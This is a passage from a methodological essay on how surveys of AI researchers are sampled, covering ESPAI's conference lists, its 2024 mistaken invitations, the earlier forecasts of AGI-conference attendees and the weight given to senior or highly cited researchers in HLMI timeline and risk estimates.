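This is a sensible rule for describing the people who do the research, many of whom are early in their careers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* found that 36% of its respondents had no doctorate, another 18% had received theirs since 2024, and only 31% had received one in 2020 or earlier. Authors as a group probably have even less experience, since conferences prefer reviewers who know the field.

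A team that wants more experienced people could require two papers, a minimum number of citations or a particular position in the author list. Each rule selects for something besides experience. Researchers in large laboratories can more easily publish two papers in a year. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, often a student, while the last author is often the supervisor, so a rule based on first authorship would give a much younger sample than one based on last authorship. The survey of AAAI and CHI authors accepted only people who had already reviewed papers, which suited its subject, checking citations. After its exclusions, 3,445 AAAI authors remained eligible.

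Little evidence suggests that a higher threshold would have changed ESPAI's 2023 forecasts. Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups by number of citations and found no significant difference in when they expected HLMI. The groups had only 53 to 63 people each, so this evidence is weak too. Keeping the low threshold and recording each person's career stage is safer, because the team can then report students and senior researchers separately. Readers who distrust first-year students can ignore their answers. Excluding students from the list would make it impossible to measure how much they affect the results.

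### The age of the list

A list built from conference papers is already old when the survey team first uses it. In December 2024, the 2024 ESPAI invited people who had published in 2023. AAAI held its 2023 conference in February, and researchers had submitted their papers the previous August. Some people therefore qualified for the survey through work they had finished before ChatGPT was released.

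Most obviously, this leaves out newcomers. Anyone whose first paper at the six venues came out in 2024 was not on the list for the 2024 round. This matters more in a fast-growing field. According to *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, submissions to AAAI rose from 1,994 in 2015 to 23,680 in 2026, or about 25% a year. If the number of authors grows that fast and nobody leaves, a list one year out of date omits a fifth of the current authors.

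Publishing the results can then add a much longer delay than the list did. On 31 October 2025, ten months after the 2024 survey, AI Impacts posted its FAQ and described the results as "coming soon". They appeared in September 2026, 21 months after people had answered. The forecasts predate every model released in 2025 and 2026, so they probably differ from what the same people would say now.

Surveys that use conference lists can avoid such a delay. The 2023 survey closed on 24 October 2023, and AI Impacts posted a summary of its results on 4 January 2024, although the journal version did not appear until October 2025. A team can also shorten the wait before the survey by collecting names as each conference announces its accepted papers and sending the invitations soon after the last announcement. Readers can allow for any remaining delay if the report gives the dates of the papers, the fieldwork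 and publication.

### The faulty list of 2024

In the 2024 round, 472 of the 2,052 responses came from people the team had invited by mistake. Portfolio does not report what caused the mistake, how the team discovered it, or what the results were before the team removed those responses. AI Impacts mentions only the remaining 1,580 people in its short announcement.

The cause matters because it determines whether removing those people solved the problem. The team may have had the right names but some wrong addresses, either because it found strangers with the same names or because a spreadsheet error matched names with the wrong addresses. In that case, the researchers who should have received those invitations may never have got one, and deleting the strangers' answers does not add the missing researchers to the sample. Alternatively, the team may have added people who did not belong, such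 as authors from the wrong year or from workshops. Everyone who did belong could then still have received an invitation, and deleting the extra answers would fix the list.

The number of wrong invitations was certainly much larger than 472, since most people don't answer surveys. If wrongly invited people were as willing to respond as the rest, about 4,600 of the 19,874 invitations went to the wrong people. If they were half as willing, which is plausible for people who found the subject irrelevant, about 7,400 did. The 10% response rate that Portfolio reports combines the two groups, so it is a poor measure of how willing the intended researchers were to take part.

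Removing the mistaken invitees could have changed the results, though probably not drastically. Among the remaining respondents, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Including the people removed would have lowered this figure to about 39% if none of them had given such an answer, and raised it to about 62% if all of them had. If the two groups had differed by ten percentage points, including both would have changed the figure by only 2.3 points.

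The forecast for HLMI is more sensitive because its 50% year moved only slightly from the previous round, from 2047 to 2042. If the wrongly invited people expected HLMI ten years later than the others, including them would have made the 2024 forecast about two years later and hidden almost half of the change. A team that removes so many people should therefore publish its main results both with and without them.

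Grace and colleagues describe their exclusions for the 2023 round in detail, including 206 participants who gave probabilities that impossibly fell over time, but they don't report removing anyone invited by mistake. Either the 2023 list had no such errors or nobody checked it in the same way. If it did contain similar errors, part of the difference between the two rounds could come from cleaning only one of the lists.

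The team can easily catch a mistake on this scale before sending anything by checking a random sample of entries by hand. For each entry, they can confirm that the person wrote one of the chosen papers and that the address is theirs. If 23% of the list is wrong, a sample of 20 entries has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one error. If the team checks 200 entries and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. As a second check, the team can use the survey to ask people where they published that year.

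The episode also weakens one of AI Impacts' criticisms of another survey. In its FAQ, AI Impacts faulted O'Donovan and colleagues for apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys, but ESPAI's own 2024 round excluded 23% of its responses. A high exclusion rate doesn't prove that either survey was done badly, and deleting responses from the wrong people is better than keeping them, but readers need to know the reason for the exclusions before they can judge them.

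### The case for a conference list

AI Impacts argues that a strength of ESPAI is writing to every author it can contact at a set of venues "rather than using less transparent judgments of expertise or organic spread". It uses "organic spread" to mean letting people pass a survey on to one another. Once the team has chosen the venues, it does not judge whether a particular person is expert enough, sensible enough or likely to give an interesting answer. Conference reviewers have already decided who gets in, for reasons unrelated to the survey.

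*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by contrast, used a sample that the researchers assembled themselves. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through professional connections and recommendations from earlier participants. They had asked those participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. This is a good way to collect a range of arguments, and long interviews can uncover reasons that a questionnaire would miss. But it can't show how common each view is, because a team with other contacts would have interviewed different people.

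Another team can build a conference list by the same rule, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019 with ESPAI's original two conferences. They also wrote again to people who had answered the 2016 survey, which requires a record of who those people were.

The organisers still use their judgement to choose the venues, the year and the threshold, but critics can see those choices and test them. They can do this much more easily than they could dispute a list of people the organisers happened to consider knowledgeable. Someone who thinks ESPAI neglects robotics, for example, can name the missing conferences and ask their authors the same questions.

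The search for addresses is the hardest step to reproduce. Another team could collect nearly the same names from the published papers, but it could not repeat a search that found some addresses "elsewhere", and AI Impacts says that its process for contacting people has varied in many small ways between rounds. Privacy prevents a team from publishing the addresses it used, but the team can publish the number of names from each venue, how many addresses came from the papers and how many from other sources, and the error rate in a sample checked by hand. Outsiders could use those figures to judge the address list even though they could not rebuild it.

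## Sampling people who work on artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, rather than one kind of task. A small minority of AI researchers work directly towards it and hold their own conferences. They appeal to survey teams because someone who attends an AGI conference has probably spent years thinking about what a human-level machine would need and what is still missing, while few authors at other AI conferences have looked closely at where AI is heading.

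Someone who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away is unlikely to spend a career trying to build it, so an AGI conference will attract few people with that view, however well informed they are. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument, and a weaker version of it for AI as a whole, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to enter the field. The problem affects much of the older evidence. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically.

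### The survey at the 2009 AGI conference

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the answers of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference held in Washington in March 2009. A 2010 magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel), describes the sample. Eleven respondents worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students. Most of the others did research for companies or independent organisations, but one was a patent attorney and one an administrator at a non-profit. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. Respondents filled in paper forms that were not anonymous, and Müller and Bostrom list the response rate as unknown.

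Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person), doing as well as an American third grader, producing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans altogether. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident AI would reach it. They then answered again assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year, although a typo on some forms changed this to $1 billion.

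According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates for passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the third-grade milestone and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Extra funding changed the predictions by only a few years. Some respondents thought it would slow progress, because researchers would turn to administration and chasing grants. Four people gave a greater than 60% chance that the first AI to pass the Turing test would lead to a bad outcome for humanity, whether an open-source project, the US military or a private company built it.

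The respondents' reasons are more informative than their median estimates. They disagreed about the order of the first three milestones. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its mental superiority to pass as human. Another thought a program might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a child. The best reason to survey this group is that few people outside AGI research would have had such arguments ready in 2009.

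The survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. Goertzel and colleagues write that their results broadly agree with two earlier polls. One was an online poll from 2007 with 888 responses, most of which put human-level AI within the next half century. The other took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference that marked 50 years of AI research, where most of the academics did not focus on AGI. Of the 123 people who answered there, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, another 41% said they never would, and 19% expected it within 50 years. The AI@50 results hardly agree with the survey's, though simulating "every aspect" of intelligence is also a harder test than a conversation. A team would have to ask AGI researchers and other AI researchers the same questions to find out how much of the difference comes from the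 people and how much from the wording.

### One questionnaire for four groups

Müller and Bostrom included people who work on AGI among the four groups they surveyed in 2012 and 2013. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. Most of them did no technical work, and they often doubted large claims about AI. The second group had attended two AGI meetings in Oxford and mostly did technical work. The third was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living AI authors. All four groups received the same questions about HLMI, under a less demanding definition than ESPAI's.

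The table's last column shows the average probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, which the form described as an existential catastrophe. They were told to assume that HLMI would exist at some point.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median 50% year | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
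| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The AGI participants expected HLMI eight to ten years sooner than the other groups. The groups differed more over what would follow. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% among the most cited authors. The AGI participants also thought both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were more likely, giving the two a combined probability of 52% on average, compared with 28% among the most cited authors. "Enthusiast" is therefore a slightly misleading word for them, because they were also the group most worried about catastrophe.

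### How the keenest group set the pooled result

The pooled 50% year is 2040, the same as the AGI participants' median, although the other three groups' medians were 2048 or later. AGI participants were 20% of the people invited but gave 42% of the answers, while members of the Greek association were 46% of those invited and gave 15%.

The median of several groups combined always lies between the lowest and highest of their separate medians, so without the AGI participants the pooled median would have been between 2048 and 2050, whatever the other groups' response rates. With the AGI participants included, response rates can change the result. For example, if 60% of AGI participants and 45% of everyone else named 2040 or earlier, then 51% of the 170 answers would be 2040 or earlier, and the pooled median would be too. If all four groups had responded at the same rate, the share would have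 been 48% and the median would have fallen after 2040.

The mix affects the estimate of risk more. Weighting the four averages by the number of people invited, instead of the number who answered, lowers the probability of an extremely bad outcome from 18% to about 12%. It also lowers the paper's best-known figure on risk, the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome, from about one in three to about one in four. Neither set of weights is right, since nobody chose the sizes of the four lists to match the field, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on who replied.

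The response rates were so uneven partly because people in the first two groups knew who had written to them, while the Greek researchers and the most cited authors mostly didn't. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the Oxford meetings. Some people belonged to more than one group, and their single response was counted once in each, so the 170 responses came from somewhat fewer than 170 people.

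Müller and Bostrom also worried that people who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea would not respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, told them that even writing such a questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". They picked 28 nonrespondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most cited authors and pressed them by personal e-mail to answer. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that nonrespondents expected HLMI later than respondents did. But three answers are too few to settle the question, and the people most hostile to the survey are the least likely to answer even when pressed. Müller and Bostrom did not follow up with the AGI group because it already appeared biased in the opposite direction.

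Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of the averages and medians, which removed some sceptics as well. Seven people ticked "never" when asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and 28 did so for a 90% chance. These answers can't be averaged, but the medians could have included them by counting "never" as later than any year.

### The 2018 comparison

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, compared AGI researchers with the main conferences more directly. In July 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm, and in August they did the same in Prague at the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence, which included that year's AGI conference. They collected 406 e-mail addresses and received 164 complete answers, with 119 from the 286 addresses collected in Stockholm and 45 from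 the 120 collected in Prague.

These counts give completion rates of about 42% for Stockholm and 37.5% for Prague, but the paper reports 37.5% for Stockholm and 50.6% for Prague. If the counts are right, the Prague attendees were no more likely to respond than the others, unlike the AGI participants in 2012. They still supplied 27% of the responses, far more than their share of the field, because the team had collected so many addresses in Prague.

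Respondents estimated when AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The questionnaire avoided the terms "AGI" and "human-level". In three of the five scenarios, many separate systems could share the work, while the other two required a single system to do 90% or 99% of the tasks. For each scenario, respondents gave the number of years until its probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

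Gruetzemacher and colleagues then estimated how much forecasts differed between the conferences among people with the same type of job, region and gender. They used the logarithm of each forecast, so the results convert into ratios. In the table, 51% means that Prague attendees expected to wait about half as long as similar people in Stockholm. The width is the number of years between a person's 10% and 90% dates. A *p*-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for statistical significance.

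| Scenario | Prague wait for a 50% chance, as a share of Stockholm's | *p* | Prague width, as a share of Stockholm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, separate systems | 69% | 0.061 | 59% |
| 90% of tasks, separate systems | 51% | 0.002 | 43% |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 50% | below 0.001 | 49% |
| 99% of tasks, separate systems | 54% | 0.002 | 54% |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 46% | below 0.001 | 47% |

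The difference is clearly significant in the four more demanding scenarios. In the mildest, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, but the paper's summary claims a significant effect on all the forecasts because it accepts *p*-values up to 0.1. The journal version, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020), *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, makes a more careful claim, reporting similar forecasts at the different conferences for the current decade and significantly shorter ones from Prague for the extreme scenarios. For 90% of tasks, the median forecast was 15 years among Prague attendees and 25 years in the whole sample. The results for the five scenarios aren't independent, because the same people answered all of them and someone who gives an early forecast for one usually gives early forecasts for the rest.

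Gruetzemacher and colleagues also conclude that the Prague attendees were less uncertain, but the attendees' ranges were narrower mostly in proportion to the shorter waits they expected. Someone who answers 10, 20 and 40 years is as uncertain, relative to how far ahead they are looking, as someone who answers 20, 40 and 80. The Prague ranges were noticeably narrower than the shorter waits would imply only for 90% of tasks with separate systems and, to a lesser extent, for 50% of tasks.

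Not all the attendees in Prague were AGI researchers. Rosa (2018), in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, writes that more than 500 people came, and that the organisers had added a track for a wider audience and merged the AGI conference with two others, on AI inspired by biology and on combining neural networks with logic. If these other attendees held more ordinary views, the gap between committed AGI researchers and researchers at the main conferences was larger than the one measured. The World Economic Forum (2018) treated attendees as experts when it reported a separate poll of them. Its article said that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within 10 years and another 28% within 20, and concluded that most experts thought it was coming "sooner rather than later".

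### How large the gap is

In both comparisons, the median forecast from people at AGI meetings was about a decade earlier. A third source shows the same pattern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had collected public predictions of human-level AI, and Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared the people who made them. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This gap is based on only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from the others. A colleague of Grace's also sorted the people into groups quickly, probably knowing some of their predictions.

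The 2011 Winter Intelligence Conference is a partial exception. Its respondents' median estimate for when human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing was 2050, the same year that the Greek association and the most cited authors later gave for HLMI, although Müller and Bostrom note that the group overlapped significantly with the one at AGI-09. The survey had 35 respondents and slightly different wording, so it doesn't overturn the pattern, but it shows that the median at a small meeting can easily shift by as much as the gap between the groups.

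People within each group disagreed with each other much more than the groups' medians differed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the standard deviation of the 50% year was 144 years among AGI participants and 110 among the most cited authors. A few very late answers inflate these figures, because the form accepted any year up to 5000. The late answers also hide the gap between the groups by making their means nearly equal, at 2073 for the AGI participants and 2072 for the most cited authors. It is fairer to compare the gap with individual respondents' uncertainty. The AGI participants' median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were 2022 and 2065, which are 43 years apart, about four times the gap between the groups.

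The results of the 2018 survey are similar, and very late years don't distort them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that conference, job, region and gender together explained between 6% and 16% of the variation in the logarithms of the 50% forecasts. The conference someone attended is therefore a weak predictor of their forecast. The choice of conferences can still change a survey's result, because individual disagreements largely cancel out in a median, but a difference shared by a whole group does not.

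### Why the gap does not show who is right

Suppose a field has 1,000 equally well-informed researchers, half of whom expect HLMI in 20 years and half in 60. If 20% of the first half and 5% of the second go into AGI, the 125 AGI researchers will expect HLMI in 28 years on average, and the other 875 in about 42. Differences in knowledge play no part in this gap, which comes entirely from who goes into AGI. Now suppose everyone starts out expecting HLMI in 42 years, 125 people go into AGI at random, and what they learn there persuades them it will take 28. A survey would find about the same two averages in both cases.

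If AGI researchers have learned something, their forecast of 28 years is better and the team should give it more weight. If the gap comes only from selection, the best way to combine everyone's judgement is to average the whole field, which gives 40 years. A team that recruits half of its respondents from AGI will get 35 instead. AI Impacts likewise says that sorting people by optimism does no harm in itself, but that bias appears when some groups supply more than their share of the predictions.

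In the collected predictions, AGI researchers give dates roughly two decades earlier than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts argues that the effect of selection is probably no larger than this gap, because the other likely causes also push AGI researchers towards early dates. But if working closely on the problem makes people more cautious, and so inclined to predict later dates, the effect of selection could be larger than the gap, because expertise would offset part of it. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could shift predictions in either direction, so its limit is only a reasonable guess.

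Another possible cause is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. Grace tried to tell the explanations apart by the shape of the forecasts. The planning fallacy might shorten every forecast by the same proportion, for instance by half, whereas selection would make AGI researchers look like the most optimistic part of the wider field. She concluded that all the explanations predict similar curves and fit the data roughly equally well. The ratios near one half from 2018 can't be evidence that the planning fallacy shortened forecasts proportionally, because the statistical model assumed a proportional difference from the start.

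The philosophers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had also thought about whether machines could be intelligent, yet their median of 2048 was close to those of the technical groups. Thinking about the question evidently doesn't lead everyone to an early date. This fits the selection explanation fairly well, but it is limited evidence because most of the philosophers lacked the technical experience that AGI researchers might have learned from.

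In 2024, conference authors put the 50% year at 2042 for machines that can do every task, close to the 2040 that AGI participants had given in 2012 for an easier milestone. AGI researchers may have seen early what others took a decade to notice, but 2042 is only a forecast, so agreement on it can't show that either group is right. AGI researchers also don't seem to have foreseen how progress would come about. At AGI-09, no specific technical approach had strong support, the largest group favoured probability theory, and most respondents doubted that massive funding would help much. The advances that have since changed people's minds came mainly from large neural networks, trained at great expense.

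A better test would score forecasts on questions that now have answers, since the gap between the groups is not evidence of accuracy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked everyone for the probability of several near-term events, including whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019 and fully automated ones by the end of 2021. Comparing the scores of the Prague and Stockholm attendees would help show whether the AGI group knew more about the near future or just expected everything sooner.

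To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to survey people before they choose a specialism and again some years later. A difference at the start would show selection, but one that grew afterwards could come from knowledge or from spending time with colleagues who share the same hopes, so this design would only partly answer the question. As with career stage, the practical approach for an ordinary survey of the field is to draw a broad list, ask each respondent how much they work on general AI, and report the AGI researchers separately.

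## Sampling the most cited and most senior researchers

A survey team that doubts that a first-year student with one paper counts as an expert can invite only the field's most distinguished researchers. Readers recognise the names, and a list of 100 people is quick to build and easy to follow up. But the team gets far fewer answers, many of them from people who became well known years ago.

### What each rule selects

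A team can rank researchers by total citations, as Müller and Bostrom did to find their 100 most cited authors, or by h-index, which depends on how many well-cited papers someone has. It can also use a list of prize winners or a learned society's fellows, or invite people it considers important.

These rules select different people. One famous paper can put its author near the top of a ranking by total citations. The h-index rewards a long run of solid papers, so a researcher who changed the field with only five papers can't score above five. The association behind the AAAI conference chooses Fellows for "significant, sustained contributions", usually over at least ten years, which rules out almost everyone who entered the field recently. Prizes tend to reward a single advance that has proved important over many years, and they produce very short lists. Three people shared the 2018 Turing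 Award for work on neural networks, and they have since disagreed in public about how dangerous AI is. Personal invitation favours people the organiser has heard of, often because they run a well-known laboratory or talk to journalists.

Citation rankings favour long careers even when quality is equal. Suppose every researcher writes four papers a year and every paper gains ten citations a year indefinitely. After five years, a researcher has about 500 citations and an h-index of 14. After 20 years, the same researcher has about 8,000 citations and an h-index of 57. A career four times as long brings four times the h-index but 16 times the citations, because there are more papers and the older ones have had longer to collect citations. Most real papers eventually gain fewer citations each year, so the actual advantage of a long career is probably smaller.

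The rankings also lag behind current work. In this example, papers from the last four years account for only 4% of the 20-year researcher's citations. Someone who stopped doing research in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would still have 96% of the citations of a colleague who continued.

Large subfields also have an advantage, because their most cited papers collect more citations. Their average paper may not, since the citations are spread over more papers. If one paper in ten cites the standard reference in its subfield, that reference gains 1,000 citations a year where researchers publish 10,000 papers and 50 where they publish 500. A list of only the most cited people will therefore consist largely of specialists from the biggest subfields. The team can reduce these problems by counting only recent citations or by taking the top few people in each subfield, but either choice changes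 who counts as elite, so the team should publish its rule.

### The poll of AAAI Fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to challenge Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that AI far more capable than people could be catastrophic. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the association sent 193 of its Fellows an anonymous survey in March. The survey's only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

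Eighty Fellows (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline that the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who also worked on the 2016 ESPAI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who chose a later date were unworried. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", although he was among the best-known researchers warning about the risk. Bostrom also thought superintelligence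 was probably far off, and his argument did not depend on its being near. They argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll could not support its headline. Its four boxes also hid much of what Fellows believed about timing, since someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have ticked a later box. Conference authors in the 2016 ESPAI gave a 50% chance of HLMI, a less demanding milestone than superintelligence, within 45 years, so most of them would presumably have ticked "more than 25 years" too. The poll is therefore poor evidence that Fellows were more sceptical than ordinary authors, although the quarter who said "never" may have been.

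Dafoe and Russell replied by citing Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. They did not mention that only 29 people had answered. If 15 of the 29 held that view, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 34% to 69%, so the true share could easily have been a little over a third.

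Etzioni responded in November that he, Dafoe and Russell all agreed on the need to assess the risk with data. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but still disagreed with the other two on many details. Both sides had appealed to eminent researchers, but they reached opposite conclusions mainly because they had asked those researchers different questions.

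### Martin Ford's interviews

Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, chose his experts by invitation. He interviewed 23 prominent people, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. He asked each for the date by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Five refused to guess, and most of the other 18 gave a date only on condition that it stay anonymous. Ford calls the exercise a "very informal survey".

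Two people gave dates on the record. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200, which were the earliest and latest dates given, according to the book's publisher, Packt Publishing. The 16 guesses between them were anonymous. Public statements alone would have shown only the two extremes, which is a good argument for offering eminent people anonymity.

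The 18 guesses averaged 2099, according to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*. Brooks's guess alone raised the average from 2093. The 2016 ESPAI's 2061 was calculated differently, so the gap between the two dates doesn't show that the field's leaders expected AGI four decades later than ordinary authors did. ESPAI averages the probabilities people give for each year, so someone who is sure that HLMI won't arrive before 2150 has the same effect on the 2061 result as someone who is sure it won't arrive before 2100. But in Ford's average, a guess of 2150 produces a later result than a guess of 2100.

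The refusals could affect the result as much as the method does. Many of the people Ford spoke to told him that the path to AGI was highly uncertain. If the five who refused to guess had all named late dates, the median would have moved from between the ninth and tenth guesses to the twelfth.

### Whether seniority changes the answers

If senior researchers hold much the same views as other researchers, an elite survey adds little to a general one. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on HLMI forecasts. But each quarter of respondents contained only 36 to 65 people, so they could have missed a large difference.

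How large depends on how much individual answers vary. The paper does not report that variation for the quarters, but another of its comparisons allows a rough estimate. Among people who answered in years, the average time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after extreme answers were trimmed (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). About 875 people answered in this format in 2023 and probably about 230 in 2022. With samples of that size, the interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of around 34 years.

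With the same spread, the top and bottom quarters, at about 57 people each, would have to differ by around 12 years for the result to be statistically significant. A real difference would have to be about 18 years for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is very large for an event that respondents as a whole put 24 years away. The test would miss a real gap of ten years, about as large as the one between people at AGI meetings and other researchers, roughly two times out of three.

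The quarters were probably so small because the team had looked up public information for only a random sample of 369 respondents, and about 62% of respondents gave a forecast for HLMI. That would leave about 228 people, almost exactly the 229 in the comparison by citations.

The 2016 round provides similarly weak evidence in the same direction. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) estimated how the expected wait for HLMI varied with citations, years since starting a doctorate, gender, region and question format. Researchers with more citations (one standard deviation above average, on a logarithmic scale) expected a wait about 10% shorter, while those with more years of experience expected one about 10% longer. Neither result was close to statistically significant. The 95% interval ranged from 30% shorter to 17% longer for citations, and from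 15% shorter to 42% longer for experience.

The same analysis clearly detected a large difference by region. People who had studied in North America as undergraduates expected to wait nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia. Seniority therefore probably matters much less than region, but the data don't rule out an effect of a decade.

The result on risk depends on what "senior" means. The table shows the share of 2023 respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if HLMI is built.

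| Group | At least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started a doctorate by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a doctorate by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in their current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. This is fair for citations, where even the most cited group is within two points of the whole sample. But the share who saw at least a 5% chance of disaster falls steadily with years in the field, and the table understates that decline because everyone with 20 years' experience is also in the groups for 5 and 10 years. That share would still have been a majority in a survey restricted to people with 10,000 citations, but just under half in one restricted to people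 with 20 years in the field. The paper does not give the group sizes, so some of the decline could be chance.

### How much a general survey loses

Senior people are less likely to answer general surveys, as the 2019 and 2023 surveys of conference authors showed. The same happened in 2016, when 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted took part. Nonrespondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Grace and colleagues call the demographic differences in that round small, but nonrespondents had 65% more citations, which is not a small difference. The ratio is about the same on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of very large numbers, so a few very highly cited people don't explain the gap.

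Even so, the effect on the overall forecast is probably modest. Suppose 30% of the people on the 2023 list had at least 1,000 citations. Since such researchers responded at 69% of the overall rate, they would make up about 21% of respondents. If they expected HLMI 18 years later than everyone else, a gap the tests could have missed, their underrepresentation would make the survey's average about 1.7 years too early. A general survey can therefore describe the field reasonably well even if leading researchers are underrepresented, but it is much less suited to describing those researchers themselves.

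### What 29 answers can establish

Twenty-nine of the 100 most cited authors answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, and their median 50% year was 2050. If the 29 were a random sample of a large population of leading researchers, each answer would have an even chance of falling below the population's true median. In 97.6% of such samples, between 9 and 20 answers would fall below it, so the true median would lie between the 9th and 21st answers, ordered from earliest to latest. The next narrower interval, from the 10th answer to the 20th, would contain it 93.9% of the time, just short of the usual 95%.

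The table gives the equivalent interval for other samples. The last column shows how much of the ordered list it covers.

| Sample | Answers | Interval for the median | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's interviews | 18 | 5th to 14th answer | 50% |
| Most cited authors, 2012–13 | 29 | 9th to 21st | 41% |
| A typical quarter in the 2023 ESPAI | 57 | 21st to 37th | 28% |
| AAAI Fellows, 2016 | 80 | 31st to 50th | 24% |
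| All HLMI forecasts in the 2023 ESPAI | 1,714 | 816th to 899th | 5% |

Whether an interval is too wide depends on the question. For the AAAI Fellows, both ends fall in "more than 25 years", so 80 answers were plenty to place the median in that box. The most cited authors gave actual years. If their answers varied as much as those in ESPAI, the interval, which covers 41% of the list, would span perhaps 30 years, and the AGI participants' median of 2040 would fall well inside it. The survey alone can't show that the most cited authors expected HLMI later than the AGI participants did.

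Halving the interval would take about four times as many answers, which here means 116, but the list has only 100 people. A team could extend the list to the top 1,000, but it would then be surveying a less exclusive group.

If the target population is exactly those 100 people, the 29 respondents are a large enough share of it to reduce the random error by about 15%. Nonresponse then becomes the bigger problem, because 71 of the 100 did not answer, but a team surveying so few people can follow up with each of them personally.

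### The case for asking a few well-placed people

Senior researchers may know things that most conference authors don't. Some have lived through earlier periods when confidence in AI was high and then collapsed. Others see unpublished results, or decide which projects a laboratory will pursue and so have some influence over what they are predicting. If these advantages make their predictions more accurate, a small sample of senior researchers could be more informative than a huge sample of conference authors.

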